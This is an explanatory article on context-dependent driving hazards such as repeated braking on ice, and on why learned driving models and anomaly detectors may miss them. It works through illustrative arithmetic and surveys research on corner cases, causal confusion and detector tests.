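# Driving hazards that depend on context, and why learned driving models may miss them

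## What a context-dependent driving hazard is

A context-dependent driving hazard is a pattern on the road that is harmless in one setting and signals danger in another. For example, when a car ahead brakes repeatedly on a dry road, the cause is usually ordinary traffic, such as a queue or a hesitant driver. On ice, the same braking may mean that the car has very little grip, in which case the car behind probably does too. Similarly, a wet road is unremarkable unless the water is deep, and so is a school bus at the kerb unless children are getting off. People who have driven through a few winters tend to link repeated braking on ice to poor grip without thinking about it. Many automated cars now run on software that learned to drive from examples, and it is much less clear that this software makes the same link.

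### Braking and grip

The friction coefficient, μ, measures the grip between tyre and road. A car's maximum deceleration is about μg, where g is the acceleration of gravity (9.81 m/s²). A car that slows at a constant rate a from speed v covers v²/(2a) before it stops, so at the limit of grip it covers v²/(2μg). The car's mass cancels out. Halving the grip doubles the braking distance, and doubling the speed quadruples it.

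| Surface | μ | Hardest braking | Stopping distance from 50 km/h | Share of the grip that braking at 1 m/s² uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry asphalt | 0.8 | 7.8 m/s² | 12 m | 13% |
| Wet asphalt | 0.4 | 3.9 m/s² | 25 m | 25% |
| Snow | 0.2 | 2.0 m/s² | 49 m | 51% |
| Ice | 0.1 | 1.0 m/s² | 98 m | all of it |

These values of μ are round numbers for illustration. On real ice, μ can be higher or lower than 0.1, depending on the ice's temperature, the water on top of it and the tyre. The distances also leave out how far the car travels before braking starts, which at 50 km/h is 14 m for each second on any surface.

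Suppose a car follows another at 50 km/h with a gap of two seconds, or 28 m, and the car in front stops instantly because it has hit something. The following driver takes one second to react, which leaves 14 m for braking. On dry asphalt the car stops after a total of 26 m, 2 m short of the car in front. On ice it hits the car in front at about 46 km/h.

The last column of the table is the most useful for interpreting repeated braking. A slowdown of 1 m/s² is gentle, and on a dry road a follower can infer little from it except that traffic is uneven. On a wet road it usually means the same, though the driver may also have met standing water or spray. On snow it uses half of the available grip, and repeated braking may mean that the driver is testing the surface. On ice it uses all of the grip, and the driver may be pressing and releasing the pedal because the car is not responding. Brake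 lights come on when the driver presses the pedal, however little the car slows. If they keep coming on while the car ahead hardly slows, that is evidence of a slippery road, though not proof, because drivers on ice also brake for queues.

Engineers' general word for what changes from row to row is "context". In *Context-Aware Intelligent Vehicles*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) define it as the conditions that give meaning to a signal or constrain a decision. For example, a pedestrian near a kerb can call for one action at noon and another at night in heavy rain. They list the road surface, along with weather and light, among the things a car should keep track of, and they describe driver-assistance systems that can warn earlier and brake more cautiously on a rainy street than on a dry one. The idea is therefore familiar to people who build cars, but it is difficult to get a learned system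 to apply it.

### The parts of a learned driving system

Automated cars usually divide driving among three modules. The perception model, which is the learned part, turns sensor data into a description of the scene: where the lanes and other cars are, and how fast those cars are moving. A planner then chooses the car's path and speed, and a controller turns that choice into steering, throttle and braking. *Space, Time, and Interaction* (Rösch, Heidecker and colleagues, 2022) describes much the same sequence and notes that published designs fit it, even when their modules have different names.

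An end-to-end model replaces most of the chain with one learned model that turns sensor data into a planned path. To handle ice in a divided system, an engineer can add a field for the road surface to the scene description and write a rule that uses it. An end-to-end model has no such field unless its builders add one. Otherwise, any information about the surface is in the model's internal numbers, if the model represents it at all.

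Much of a learned driving model's training consists of copying human drivers, though other methods exist, such as practice in simulation. Developers record people driving, cut the recordings into short stretches and have the model produce a path for each one. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to bring its path closer to the human's. In its basic form, this procedure doesn't label dangerous stretches or record why the driver slowed down.

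Rösch and colleagues write that such a model would have to capture the probability distribution of a road user's next state, given its present state, its earlier states, the control input (such as braking) and the context, which includes road and weather conditions. Ice is part of the context, so the same history and the same braking give a different next position on an icy road. They add that in practice nobody has all the context variables, and that developers approximate the true distribution with a dataset or a simpler model.

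### Contextual anomalies

Data analysts encountered this kind of dependence long before it became a problem for cars. *Conditional Anomaly Detection* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2007) separates environmental attributes from those that can be signs of trouble. A user would never take an environmental attribute as a sign of trouble in itself, but it changes what the user should expect of the other attributes.

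Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar (2009), in *Anomaly Detection*, call the two sorts contextual and behavioural attributes, and use them to define a contextual anomaly as an observation that is common overall but improbable in its context. If y is the behaviour and c is the context, p(y) is unremarkable but p(y | c) is low. Their first example is a temperature of 35°F (about 2°C), which is normal in winter at a certain place but anomalous there in summer. Another is a shopper who usually spends $100 a week and $1,000 in the week of Christmas, but then spends $1,000 in a week in July. They distinguish contextual anomalies from point anomalies, which are single observations far from all the others, and from collective anomalies, which are groups of observations that may each look normal and are odd only together.

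For the car ahead, the surface is the contextual attribute and the braking is the behavioural one. These categories fit well, except that a video frame from a car doesn't include a value for μ. In both examples above, the context is the date, which is already in the data, as it is for every card payment. Chandola and colleagues point out that the analyst has to specify the context as part of the problem, and that the techniques are difficult to apply when the context is hard to define.

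*Deep Context-Aware Novelty Detection* (Rushe and Mac Namee, 2020) shows how much a detector can depend on having the context. The experiment used a standard collection of handwritten digits and three artificial contexts: 0, 1 and 2 were normal in the first, 3, 4 and 5 in the second, and 6, 7 and 8 in the third. The same digit was therefore normal in one context and novel in another. A detector that receives only the picture has to give identical pictures the same score, so it must be wrong in one of the two contexts, and more training on pictures cannot fix this. Rushe and Mac Namee gave the network the context as a label. Across these digits and a large set of recordings from industrial machines, a single network with labels did about as well as separate networks for each context, and sometimes better. This is encouraging, but the network was given the correct label, and getting that label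 is the hard part for a car on a winter road.

### Corner cases and their levels

Researchers on automated driving more often speak of corner cases, meaning rare or difficult situations that a system may handle badly, but they do not agree on a more exact definition. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben et al., 2021) counts any input that leads to unexpected or incorrect behaviour. Others define corner cases by the training data, as *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) does. *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Bolte, Bär et al., 2019) requires a relevant object in a relevant location that the system cannot predict. An aircraft that suddenly enters the picture is unpredictable, but it does not meet this definition because the sky is not a relevant location.

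Koopman and colleagues, whom Rösch and colleagues cite, define a corner case as a coincidence of several inputs that are each normal. This definition suits the braking example best, since brake lights are normal and so is ice in January. The definition from Bolte and colleagues suits it badly because it excludes predictable situations, on the ground that a driving system will handle them adequately. A car that rolls on across ice with its brake lights lit is still a warning, even though its motion may be very easy to predict from one video frame to the next.

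*Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) sorts corner cases into five levels by how hard they should be to detect, and much later work relies on this scheme. The lowest is the pixel level, which includes dead pixels and glare. The domain level covers a change of setting, such as heavy snow or the first drive on the left-hand side of the road. The object level covers things that do not belong on a road (the paper's example is a bear in a residential area). The scene level covers familiar objects in unfamiliar numbers or places. The highest is the scenario level, which covers events that unfold over a sequence of images, such as a person stepping out from behind a parked trailer.

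At the scene level, this scheme uses "contextual anomaly" much more narrowly than Chandola's survey does, to mean a known object in an unusual place, such as a tree that has fallen on the street or a car on the pavement. Location is the only context, and the object's presence is the only behaviour. One of Breitenstein and colleagues' examples goes further. Oil spilled on a street is no longer visible, but the traffic cones around it are still there. The cones are a visible sign of an invisible loss of grip, as brake lights are on ice. Otherwise the scheme classifies the parts of the braking example separately, with snow along the road as a domain shift and a slow car ahead as a scenario, and no level covers the two together.

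The narrow sense has shaped what people test. In its table of camera methods, *Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving*, by Bogdoll, Nitsche and Zöllner, labels eight methods "contextual". Six of those were tested on Lost and Found, a collection of road scenes with obstacles lying on the road. A method said to detect contextual anomalies in driving has therefore probably been tested on obstacles such as fallen cargo, not on hazards such as ice.

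Two papers extend the levels. *An Application-Driven Conceptualization of Corner Cases for Perception in Highly Automated Driving* (Heidecker and colleagues, 2021) applies them to radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) as well as cameras, and adds a layer for cases that arise from the learning method itself. *Space, Time, and Interaction* (Rösch and colleagues) moves from images to trajectories, the recorded paths of road users over time. It sorts corner cases into 31 categories by where in the driving system or its surroundings the problem starts and by what data an observer needs to notice it. *ExceptionDrive* (2026), a test set for planners, still cites it alongside the two earlier schemes.

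The trajectory version comes closest to context-dependent hazards. A car that runs a red light may follow exactly the same path as one that crosses on green, so an observer must also know the state of the light to tell them apart. The scheme also includes ice, in the entry "near collision due to skidding on ice", but Rösch and colleagues file it among the cases that an observer can detect from road users' trajectories, with no information about the surroundings. That is reasonable for searching a recording afterwards, because a near collision is visible in the paths. It does not help a car approaching the ice, because the paths may look ordinary before the skid and a warning depends on information about the surface.

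### Rare, anomalous and dangerous

Discussions of corner cases do not always distinguish rare, anomalous, and dangerous situations. A situation is rare if it seldom occurs, anomalous if it departs from what one should expect in its context, and dangerous if it is likely to lead to harm. Bogdoll and colleagues use "anomaly" and "corner case" interchangeably, and Breitenstein and colleagues define an "anomalous scenario" as both unfamiliar and dangerous.

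Each property can occur without the others, as examples from the same papers show. A car comes to a railway crossing with its gates open, a situation unlike any in the training data. It is rare, but open gates are expected when no train is coming, and it is safe to cross. In another example, a pedestrian kneels in the middle of the road to tie her shoes while the nearest car is still far away. Kneeling pedestrians are common enough, but kneeling in the roadway is rare, as the combination of behaviour and place must be in any contextual anomaly. At that distance, the anomaly is harmless. Finally, a car overtakes a cyclist on a street without a cycle lane, which is common and expected but can kill the cyclist.

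Danger matters most, but common measurements leave it out. In *What Does Really Count?*, Breitenstein, Heidecker and colleagues (2023) object that researchers typically score perception models with metrics that do not reflect how severe a missed detection is.

Repeated braking on ice is more like the cyclist example than it may seem. Suppose a fleet records 1,000 hours of driving, 10 of them on ice, and repeated braking occurs in half of the icy hours and a fifth of the others. The pattern is then common overall and more common on ice, so it is not a contextual anomaly by Chandola's definition. It would be one if drivers mostly avoided braking on ice. Whether the pattern is an anomaly therefore depends on how people drive in winter, while the danger depends on μ. Rarity doesn't identify the hazard either, because the five icy hours with repeated braking are as rare as the five without it.

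## Why a learned model can miss such a hazard

A model trained on recorded driving could miss a context-dependent hazard for four reasons. It may average over road surfaces. The recordings may contain too few examples of the hazard to affect training. The model may have learned to respond to the wrong cue. Or its input may lack information about the road surface.

To test these arguments with invented numbers, suppose a fleet has recorded a million time windows of a few seconds each. The road is icy in 1% of them and dry in the rest. The car ahead brakes repeatedly in 5% of the icy windows and 5% of the dry ones. Danger (a collision or a near miss) follows repeated braking in 0.1% of cases on a dry road and 20% on ice.

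| | Dry road | Ice | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time windows | 990,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Windows with repeated braking | 49,500 | 500 | 50,000 |
| Of these, dangerous | about 50 | 100 | about 150 |
| Share dangerous | 0.1% | 20% | 0.3% |

### Averaging over road surfaces

Consider a model that estimates danger from the braking alone. The best it can do is to reproduce the average over both surfaces:

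P(danger | braking) = 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.00299

The model estimates the chance of danger at about 0.3%, which is three times too high on a dry road and 67 times too low on ice. A check of the model's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem, because danger does follow in 0.3% of the cases where the model gives that estimate. But two thirds of the dangerous cases come from the 1% of braking windows on ice.

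An anomaly detector would not help either. Suppose it raises an alarm for any pattern that occurs in fewer than 1% of windows. Repeated braking occurs in 5%, so it raises no alarm. Adding the surface to its input changes nothing if it measures how common the pattern is on that surface, because repeated braking also occurs in 5% of windows on ice. A detector that measures how often ice and repeated braking occur together would get 0.05% and raise an alarm, but it would also raise one for harmless events that are equally rare.

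King, Coskun and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Context-Conditioned Anomaly Detection for Tabular Data*, explain when information about the context does help a detector. Their data are tables, such as records of computer use, but the reasoning is general. For a behaviour Y and a context C, the law of total variance is:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | C)] + Var(E[Y | C])

The first term is the average spread within a context, and the second measures how far apart the contexts' averages are. A detector that ignores context has to tolerate both kinds of spread, while one that conditions on context has to tolerate only the first and can therefore detect smaller deviations. In the braking example, though, the average of Y is 5% on both surfaces, so the second term is zero and conditioning on the surface doesn't make the detector more sensitive. The surfaces differ in what happens after the braking, and a detector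 trained only on how often events occur has no information about that.

The averaging argument is arithmetic and applies to a surface-blind model of any size. It does not establish whether real models are blind to the surface, and an image of a snowy street contains plenty of evidence about grip. The factor of 67 also depends on the assumption that drivers brake repeatedly just as often on ice as elsewhere. If they braked repeatedly in half of all icy windows, repeated braking would itself be evidence of ice, and the surface-blind model's estimate would rise to 1.9%, which is still ten times too low.

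### Too few examples of the combination

A model whose input reveals the road surface can, in principle, learn that braking on ice is different. It has 500 windows to learn this from, 100 of them dangerous, which is enough to estimate the 20% risk with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The model may still miss the hazard because these windows have very little weight in training.

Training reduces a model's average loss. For a planner that copies human drivers, the loss typically measures the distance between its path and the human's. Suppose the average error is 0.6 m in ordinary windows and 3.6 m in the 500 windows with braking on ice. Those 500 account for 0.3% of the total error. Removing the extra 3 m from each would lower the average by 1.5 mm, whereas improving the ordinary windows by 1 cm would lower it by 10 mm. If the model's capacity is limited, or its developers stop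 training early, its predictions are likely to improve in the ordinary windows first. Squaring the errors raises the share of the 500 windows to 1.8%, which is still small.

Whether a model learns to use the road surface depends heavily on its training target. If dangerous windows were labelled and a model were trained to predict danger with the standard logarithmic loss, using the surface would give it a 37% lower loss on windows with repeated braking than ignoring it. With a gain that large, the model would probably learn to use the surface. In plain imitation, the model learns only from the human's path, and a careful driver behind a braking car on ice may do no more than ease off the accelerator a little early.

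The number of relevant examples also falls quickly with each added condition. If a quarter of the 500 windows are at night, a tenth of those are on a bend, and a tenth of those have a lorry in front, only about one window meets all three conditions.

Real datasets are unbalanced in much simpler ways. Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* that about 75% of nuScenes, a widely used collection of recorded driving, is simple straight driving. They trained VAD, an end-to-end model, on nuScenes, and its average path error was 0.61 m over the whole test set but 0.91 m on turns. The lack of examples may not explain the whole gap, because turns may also be harder to predict. Braking on ice is far less common than turning, so datasets probably contain even fewer examples of it.

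Skilled human drivers add to the shortage by avoiding the situations a model would learn most from. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) searched recordings for moments when a moving car had a stationary object 8 to 45 m ahead in its path. They found 273, but most of the objects were cars parked at the kerb, and the moving car never had to brake. They were testing NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5, a vision-language-action model, which is a vision-language model that also produces a driving path. Only 2.5% of its sampled paths ran into the object on these recordings, compared with 58.1% in simulated scenes with an obstacle in the lane. A shortage of dangerous cases can therefore hide a model's failures from the people testing it, as well as leave the model with too few examples to learn from.

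### Wrong cues

Even with plenty of examples, a model may learn to brake in response to the wrong thing. Researchers call this causal confusion. A model that imitates a human mistakes something that merely accompanies the human's decision for its cause.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate it with a light on the dashboard that comes on whenever the driver brakes. One model receives images that include the dashboard, and an otherwise identical model receives the same images with the dashboard masked. In the recordings the light is an excellent predictor of braking, so the first model can reach a low training error by braking when the light is on. On the road, the light stays off until something presses the brake, and the model fails to brake for a pedestrian. The masked model has no such shortcut and has to use the pedestrian.

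De Haan and colleagues used the dashboard light only as an illustration, and ran their experiments on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. They trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, but also gave some of them the demonstrator's previous action, which in the Atari games appeared as a small number on the screen. These networks needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, they predicted the expert's moves on unseen demonstrations better than the other networks did, but scored lower when they played.

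A learned model can miss such a hazard because the driver's previous and current actions share a cause. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes the hazard that made the driver brake as a hidden common cause of the braking and the brake light. The light and the braking go together while the human drives, but once the model drives, its own actions determine whether the light is on, so the association no longer helps it decide when to brake.

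De Haan and colleagues cite a driving experiment that Wang and colleagues ran in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A model given the car's past positions predicted human driving better than one without them (a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better). But when the two models drove, the one with the history went about half as far as the other and needed 2.9 interventions against 1.3. It also had more collisions, 6.5 against 3.4, though the spread in both figures was wide.

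A car's own recent motion is probably the misleading cue that a learned driving model is most likely to rely on. Speed changes little from one moment to the next, so "carry on as before" is a good prediction for most of a recording. Researchers already knew this reliance as the inertia problem when *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* appeared in 2021. One early remedy, used in a system called ChauffeurNet, was to hide the car's past motion at random during training. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) lists several later ones, including practice in a simulator with rewards designed to teach the model cause and effect.

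A learned model could appear to handle ice even if it ignores the road surface. Human drivers usually slow down on ice, so in most recorded clips of icy driving the car is already moving slowly, and a model that continues at the current speed will produce a sensible path. Its error would show up on the first icy bridge after a dry stretch, where the car has still been moving at a dry-road speed.

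#### Evidence from current models

Several recent experiments test how much end-to-end models depend on such cues. When Tang and colleagues falsely set VAD's speed input to zero, its average path error rose from 0.61 to 5.54 m, and its driving score in closed-loop simulation fell from 44 to 15. Their own model, which handles the scene and the car's motion in separate branches before combining them, did better, but its path error still rose from 0.47 to 4.08 m. This is a harsh test, because any planner needs to know how fast the car is going. A good human driver with a broken speedometer and no sense of motion would also plan badly. The result shows that the models depend heavily on speed, but not whether they depend on it more than they should.

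In *CADET*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed each detected road user in turn from the input to the planning stage of SparseDrive, a public end-to-end model, and measured how much the planned path changed. They classed a road user as relevant if its position, speed and type meant it could physically affect the car. Over 81 frames and about 4,000 detections, relevant road users had 9.5 times as much influence on average as irrelevant ones, which is a good result for the planner. However, removing the most influential irrelevant road user in a frame changed the path as much as removing an average relevant one. That comparison is somewhat unfair because it sets the largest of many values against a mean, and with about 50 detections per frame, the largest value will be high partly by chance.

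The physical test in *CADET* has a more serious limitation for context-dependent hazards. It counts a road user as irrelevant if it is well outside the car's path and not on course to meet it. The test could therefore count a car sliding in the next lane as irrelevant, even though the slide is strong evidence that the road is icy. The audit might then classify a planner's response to that car as a false cue.

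Guo and colleagues have good reason to use physics, since statistics from training data cannot expose a false cue that holds throughout those data. They built an artificial set of scenes with a simple planner that wrongly braked for mailboxes in all weathers and for billboards only in sunshine. A statistical check for cues whose influence varies with the weather could catch the billboards but not the mailboxes, because the mailboxes' influence was the same in all weathers, as one would expect of a true cause.

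Cercola and colleagues ran probably the most informative of these tests, because they changed the hazard itself. They built pairs of simulated scenes that differed only in whether a stationary obstacle was in the lane. A simple classifier could detect the obstacle from Alpamayo-1.5's internal numbers almost perfectly (an area under the curve of 0.998, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). Yet in every scene with the obstacle 8 to 12 m away, the planned path ran into it. Most plans at 8 m braked nearly to a stop, but too late to avoid the obstacle.

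The failure persisted when the model could keep replanning. In 24 reconstructed scenes, the car ahead stopped and Alpamayo-1.5 had to brake to avoid it. It drove about 2 m/s slower than in the same scenes when the car ahead kept going, but still hit the stopped car in 13 of the 24.

Cercola and colleagues removed one input at a time to see how each affected the plan. Removing the car's own motion history changed the planned speed and distance roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras did, and about twelve times as much in a sample of work zones, dense pedestrian traffic and other unusual scenes. The cameras mattered far more for steering. These ablations have the same weakness as the false-speed test, because a planner needs to know the car's speed. The paired scenes avoid this weakness, and they show that the model had the relevant information but made too little use of it.

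None of these tests concerned grip, but the result is relevant to driving on ice. In a related test with a stationary car, the model could still have avoided a collision by braking at 0.35 to 1.4 m/s², which is gentle on a dry road. The limit on ice may be about 1 m/s², in which case some of those stops would already have been impossible.

#### A remedy that averages

Some researchers try to remove false cues during training. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAD*, retrain VAD with a set of prototypes that stand for different driving contexts, and report that the resulting planner copes better with biased and noisy data. Guo and colleagues give the formula behind this approach, in which S is the perceived scene, Y is the plan and c is the context, such as the weather:

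P(Y | do(S)) = Σ P(Y | S, c) P(c), summed over all contexts c

The formula removes associations that arise only because certain contexts produce both certain scenes and certain plans. But when used to estimate danger after repeated braking, it gives the same 0.3% as a model that ignores the surface. For a context-dependent hazard, the planner needs the formula's term for ice rather than the sum over all contexts. A method for removing false influences of context can therefore also remove true ones, and developers would have to test for that separately. *CausalVAD* doesn't necessarily make cars drive worse on ice, since its planner still receives images of the road.

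### Context missing from the input

*A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* defines a corner case by the training data alone. A sensor sample x with label y is a corner case if

P(x, y) ≈ 0

where P is the distribution of the training data. The paper distinguishes unfamiliar objects in an otherwise familiar image from changes to the whole image, such as fog. One motive for the definition is that lists of difficult situations go out of date. An earlier scheme counts a traffic jam as an anomaly, for example, though some commercial systems drive themselves only in traffic jams.

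The paper states that, under this definition, a situation is no longer a corner case once developers add it to the training data. This makes sense for perception, which depends on whether the model has had a chance to learn what something looks like, but it makes less sense for danger. The invented recordings contain 500 windows with repeated braking on ice, so the situation is not a corner case for a model trained on them, but its risk is still 20%.

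The paper's definition covers single samples and leaves sequences to future work. The paper recognises that some cases do not fit this definition, and calls them observability corner cases. In these, the current sample lacks the necessary context, so the system has to infer it from earlier events or prior knowledge. In the paper's example, a driver should go slowly past a row of parked cars because a child could run out.

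Ice is often an observability case. In a single frame, a thin layer of clear ice on asphalt can look like a wet or even a dry road. When it does, a model cannot tell the contexts apart, as with the handwritten digits. It can only weigh the possibilities, which with no other information gives 0.3% again.

Real inputs are seldom so poor, however. Suppose that the air is below 2°C in 10% of driving, and that all the ice occurs in that 10%. Suppose also that in half of the braking windows on ice, the brake lights of the car ahead come on while it hardly slows, and that this happens in 2% of the braking windows on other roads. Bayes' rule then gives these estimates after repeated braking:

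| Information in the input | Probability of ice | Estimated danger |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the car ahead brakes repeatedly | 1% | 0.3% |
| The air is also below 2°C | 10% | 2.1% |
| The car ahead also hardly slows | 74% | 15% |
| The surface is certainly ice | 100% | 20% |

Two ordinary cues, neither conclusive alone, together bring the estimate most of the way to the correct value. One is the temperature, which most cars already measure. The other requires a model to compare a car's brake lights with its motion over several seconds, so a single frame is not enough. Weather services can add further information, and Liu and colleagues note that some vehicles already estimate slipperiness from wheel slip.

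The argument that a model misses hazards because it lacks context is strongest for models that work on single images, and much weaker for models with a memory and a full set of sensors. But memory can also cause errors, because it includes the car's own past motion. *Not All History Helps* (2026) observes that trends from earlier plans can mislead a planner when the car brakes, stops or sets off again, and proposes suppressing the history at those moments. A designer who wants a model to recognise ice from the past ten seconds has to give it the history of the scene without encouraging it to copy the car's past speed.

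### The case for more data and broader training

Many developers would reply that all four problems arise because the models are too small and have had too little training, and there is evidence for this view. According to *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), the loss on unseen data typically follows a power law, L ∝ βxᶜ, where x is the amount of training data and c is a negative constant. If c were −0.2, ten times the data would reduce the loss by 37%. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) summarizes several driving studies that found similar steady gains, including one in which both open-loop and closed-loop results improved roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data.

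More data also means more rare cases. A fleet that records 100 million windows instead of one million will have 50,000 with repeated braking on ice, 10,000 of them dangerous. Such windows remain the same fraction of the data, but they can account for more of the error left to reduce as the model improves on ordinary driving. If training reduces the average error in ordinary windows from 0.6 to 0.1 m while errors on ice stay at 3.6 m, the ice windows go from 0.3% of the total error to 1.8%.

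Developers can help this happen by searching their recordings for icy roads or by simulating the same scene with different values of μ. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a study by Zheng and colleagues in which adding rare scenarios improved a model more than adding randomly chosen ones.

*DriveVLA-W0* also changes the training target by adding world modelling, so the model also learns to predict how the scene will develop. This could matter a lot for ice. To predict where the car ahead will be two seconds after its brake lights come on, a model must account for grip, whether or not the human driver behind reacted to it. Every braking car on ice then provides a training signal, including the 400 out of 500 cases in which nothing dangerous happened.

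Finally, a model can learn about ice from text rather than from driving, just as a person who has only read about black ice may slow down on a first winter drive. Vision-language models have trained on a great deal of text that describes slippery roads, and *Think Densely, Act Sparsely* (2026) credits their world knowledge with significant improvements in how well driving systems generalise. If such a model has learned the link between ice and braking before it trains on any driving, the number of windows of icy driving in the recordings matters much less.

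#### Which arguments survive

These points answer most of the argument from scarcity. If developers repeat each of the 500 windows 20 times during training, their share rises from 0.05% to about 1%, and simulation can raise it further. The remaining problem is combinations that nobody has thought to collect. Scaling studies provide little reassurance about these because they mostly report averages. The average error could fall by a third without any change in the errors on 500 windows out of a million.

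More data does not solve the averaging problem in a model that cannot detect the road surface. With unlimited recordings, its estimate of the danger would settle at 0.299%. Repeating the icy examples twentyfold would raise the estimate to 3.4%, which is still six times too low on ice and is now 34 times too high on a dry road. The car would be too cautious in ordinary traffic and still not cautious enough in winter. The model would stop averaging only if its input contained evidence about the surface and training rewarded using it. World modelling and longer histories are more promising for this than more data alone.

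Broad pretraining can supply some of the context a driving model lacks, such as the knowledge that ice is slippery, but it cannot establish whether a particular stretch of road is icy. The model has to get that information from a sensor, a weather service, or the behaviour of the cars ahead. If none of these shows any sign of ice, training cannot help, and the only safe course is to drive as if the road might be icy.

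The argument that models learn the wrong cues holds up best as training data grows. More recordings of the same kind of driving repeat the same correlations, and a car's past speed will predict its next speed as well in a billion windows as in a million. More data can help, since extra demonstrations eventually overcame the false cue in some of the experiments by de Haan and colleagues. But Alpamayo-1.5, a recent model with broad pretraining, still depended mainly on the car's own speed.

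There is also evidence that knowledge in a vision-language-action model can have little effect on the path it plans. When Cercola and colleagues turned a stopped car 8 m ahead from lane-aligned to sideways, the share of Alpamayo-1.5's written reasoning that called for a stop rose from 10% to 99%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 m. One possible explanation, from Yang, Chen and colleagues' *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models What to See and Where to Look* (2026), is that heavily text-based training teaches a model what things are but not the spatial detail it needs to plan a path.

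Training a general model to drive may even weaken its understanding of driving scenes. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models which things in a scene were affecting the car and what would happen if they changed. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, and four did worse than chance. Models that answered better did not tend to plan better paths. Driving models scored 2 to 34 percentage points lower than general models with the same language component. This wide range suggests that the loss is avoidable, and Chembu and colleagues attribute it to how developers set the rewards in training, not to the size or design of the models.

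In the most hopeful result for learned models, Cercola and colleagues steered Alpamayo-1.5 away from the obstacle without retraining it, by adding a penalty while it generated paths. When the penalty used the obstacle's exact position, the share of paths that hit the obstacle fell from 58.1% to 14.5%. At new sites, a version that located the obstacle from the model's own internal numbers reduced the share from 65.0% to 11.7%. The model could evidently brake, and it had most of the information it needed. The same approach might work for ice, but the penalty would have to include the friction coefficient, μ.

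## Tests of detectors that look for abnormal scenes

Developers can run a separate detector alongside the planner to catch hazards that the planner may miss. The detector raises an alarm when a scene departs from normal driving. Such detectors often learn from normal driving alone, because dangerous examples are expensive to collect and no collection could include every kind of accident (Ji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024, *An Expert Ensemble for Detecting Anomalous Scenes, Interactions, and Behaviors*). A detector trained this way might still raise an alarm at an event that nobody foresaw.

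Context-dependent hazards are harder for such a detector because it has to give the same pattern a low score in one setting and a high score in another. A test can show whether it does this only if the pattern appears in both settings with different labels, and most tests have a simpler design.

### How a detector scores a scene

Many detectors score a scene by trying to rebuild it. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then reconstructs the input from them. Training adjusts it until normal driving comes out nearly unchanged. The few numbers leave little room for anything else, so unfamiliar input comes out distorted. If S is the recorded path of a car and Ŝ is the reconstruction, the anomaly score is the size of the difference:

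α = ‖S − Ŝ‖

Other detectors predict the next video frame, or the next position of each car, and use the prediction error as the score. A variant compares successive predictions of the same moment with each other. At ten frames per second, a detector that predicts one second ahead makes ten predictions of where a car will be at a given moment. If another car hits it during that second, the predictions made before the collision differ from those made after, and their standard deviation rises.

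Detectors that rely on prediction error can miss a slow slide, which matters on ice. Ji and colleagues give the example of a car that slips forward slowly and hits the car in front. The prediction error stays small because each frame looks much like the last. They therefore add a reconstruction score, which should rise only once the gap is abnormally small, because normal driving contains no scenes in which the car ahead is so close and still getting closer.

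Density methods measure how many training examples resemble a new one. A network turns each image into a list of numbers, and the detector might use the distance from the new image's list to its 50th nearest neighbour in the training data. An isolation forest does something similar with tables. It cuts the data at random values of random features until every row is on its own. Unusual rows need fewer cuts, so the score is

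s = 2^(−E[h]/c)

where E[h] is the average number of cuts that isolate the row and c is a constant that depends on the number of rows. Scores close to 1 indicate an anomaly.

None of these scores depends on context unless the builders supply it. If they only add it to the input, the detector may still raise alarms at rare but harmless combinations. A detector can instead predict the behaviour from the context and score how far the actual behaviour differs from the prediction. For example, it could predict how much a car should slow down for a given brake pedal pressure and slope.

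The last step is to choose a threshold above which a score raises an alarm. Two common measures describe how well the scores separate abnormal examples from normal ones. The area under the curve is the probability that a random abnormal example scores higher than a random normal one. The false-alarm rate at 95% detection is the share of normal examples that raise an alarm when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the abnormal ones.

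### Sudden braking and crashes on video

In *Hybrid Video Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Bogdoll, Imhof and colleagues (2024) tested their detector, HF2-VADAD, on braking by the car ahead. One of its networks reconstructs optical flow (the apparent motion of each pixel between frames), and another uses the result to predict the next image. They trained it on more than 30,000 frames of normal driving from the CARLA driving simulator, in four cities with different weather and traffic. They then tested it on 13 simulated drives behind a car that occasionally braked suddenly to a stop, harder than any car in the training data.

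HF2-VADAD's area under the curve was 0.79 when Bogdoll and colleagues supplied the exact position of every vehicle in the image, and 0.67 when an ordinary object detector found the vehicles instead. In heavy rain the object detector sometimes missed vehicles, so HF2-VADAD could not score them. HF2-VADAD also gave high anomaly scores to cars that were simply turning, perhaps because the training data contained few of them.

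The results varied with the weather, but in no clear direction. With exact positions, the area under the curve fell in rain from 0.81 to 0.74 in cities but rose from 0.75 to 0.92 on highways. There were only about three drives for each of the four conditions (thirteen in total), so these differences may come from individual drives rather than the weather.

The labels did not vary with the weather. Sudden braking was labelled abnormal in both sunshine and rain, so a detector could get a perfect score just by measuring how hard the car ahead brakes. Such a detector would be least useful on ice, where even the hardest possible braking is gentle enough to pass as normal. HF2-VADAD would also have trouble using the road surface as context, because its networks receive small crops of the vehicles that show little of the road. Nearly all of its performance came from optical flow. Leaving out image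 prediction did not change the area under the curve, while image prediction alone gave 0.69.

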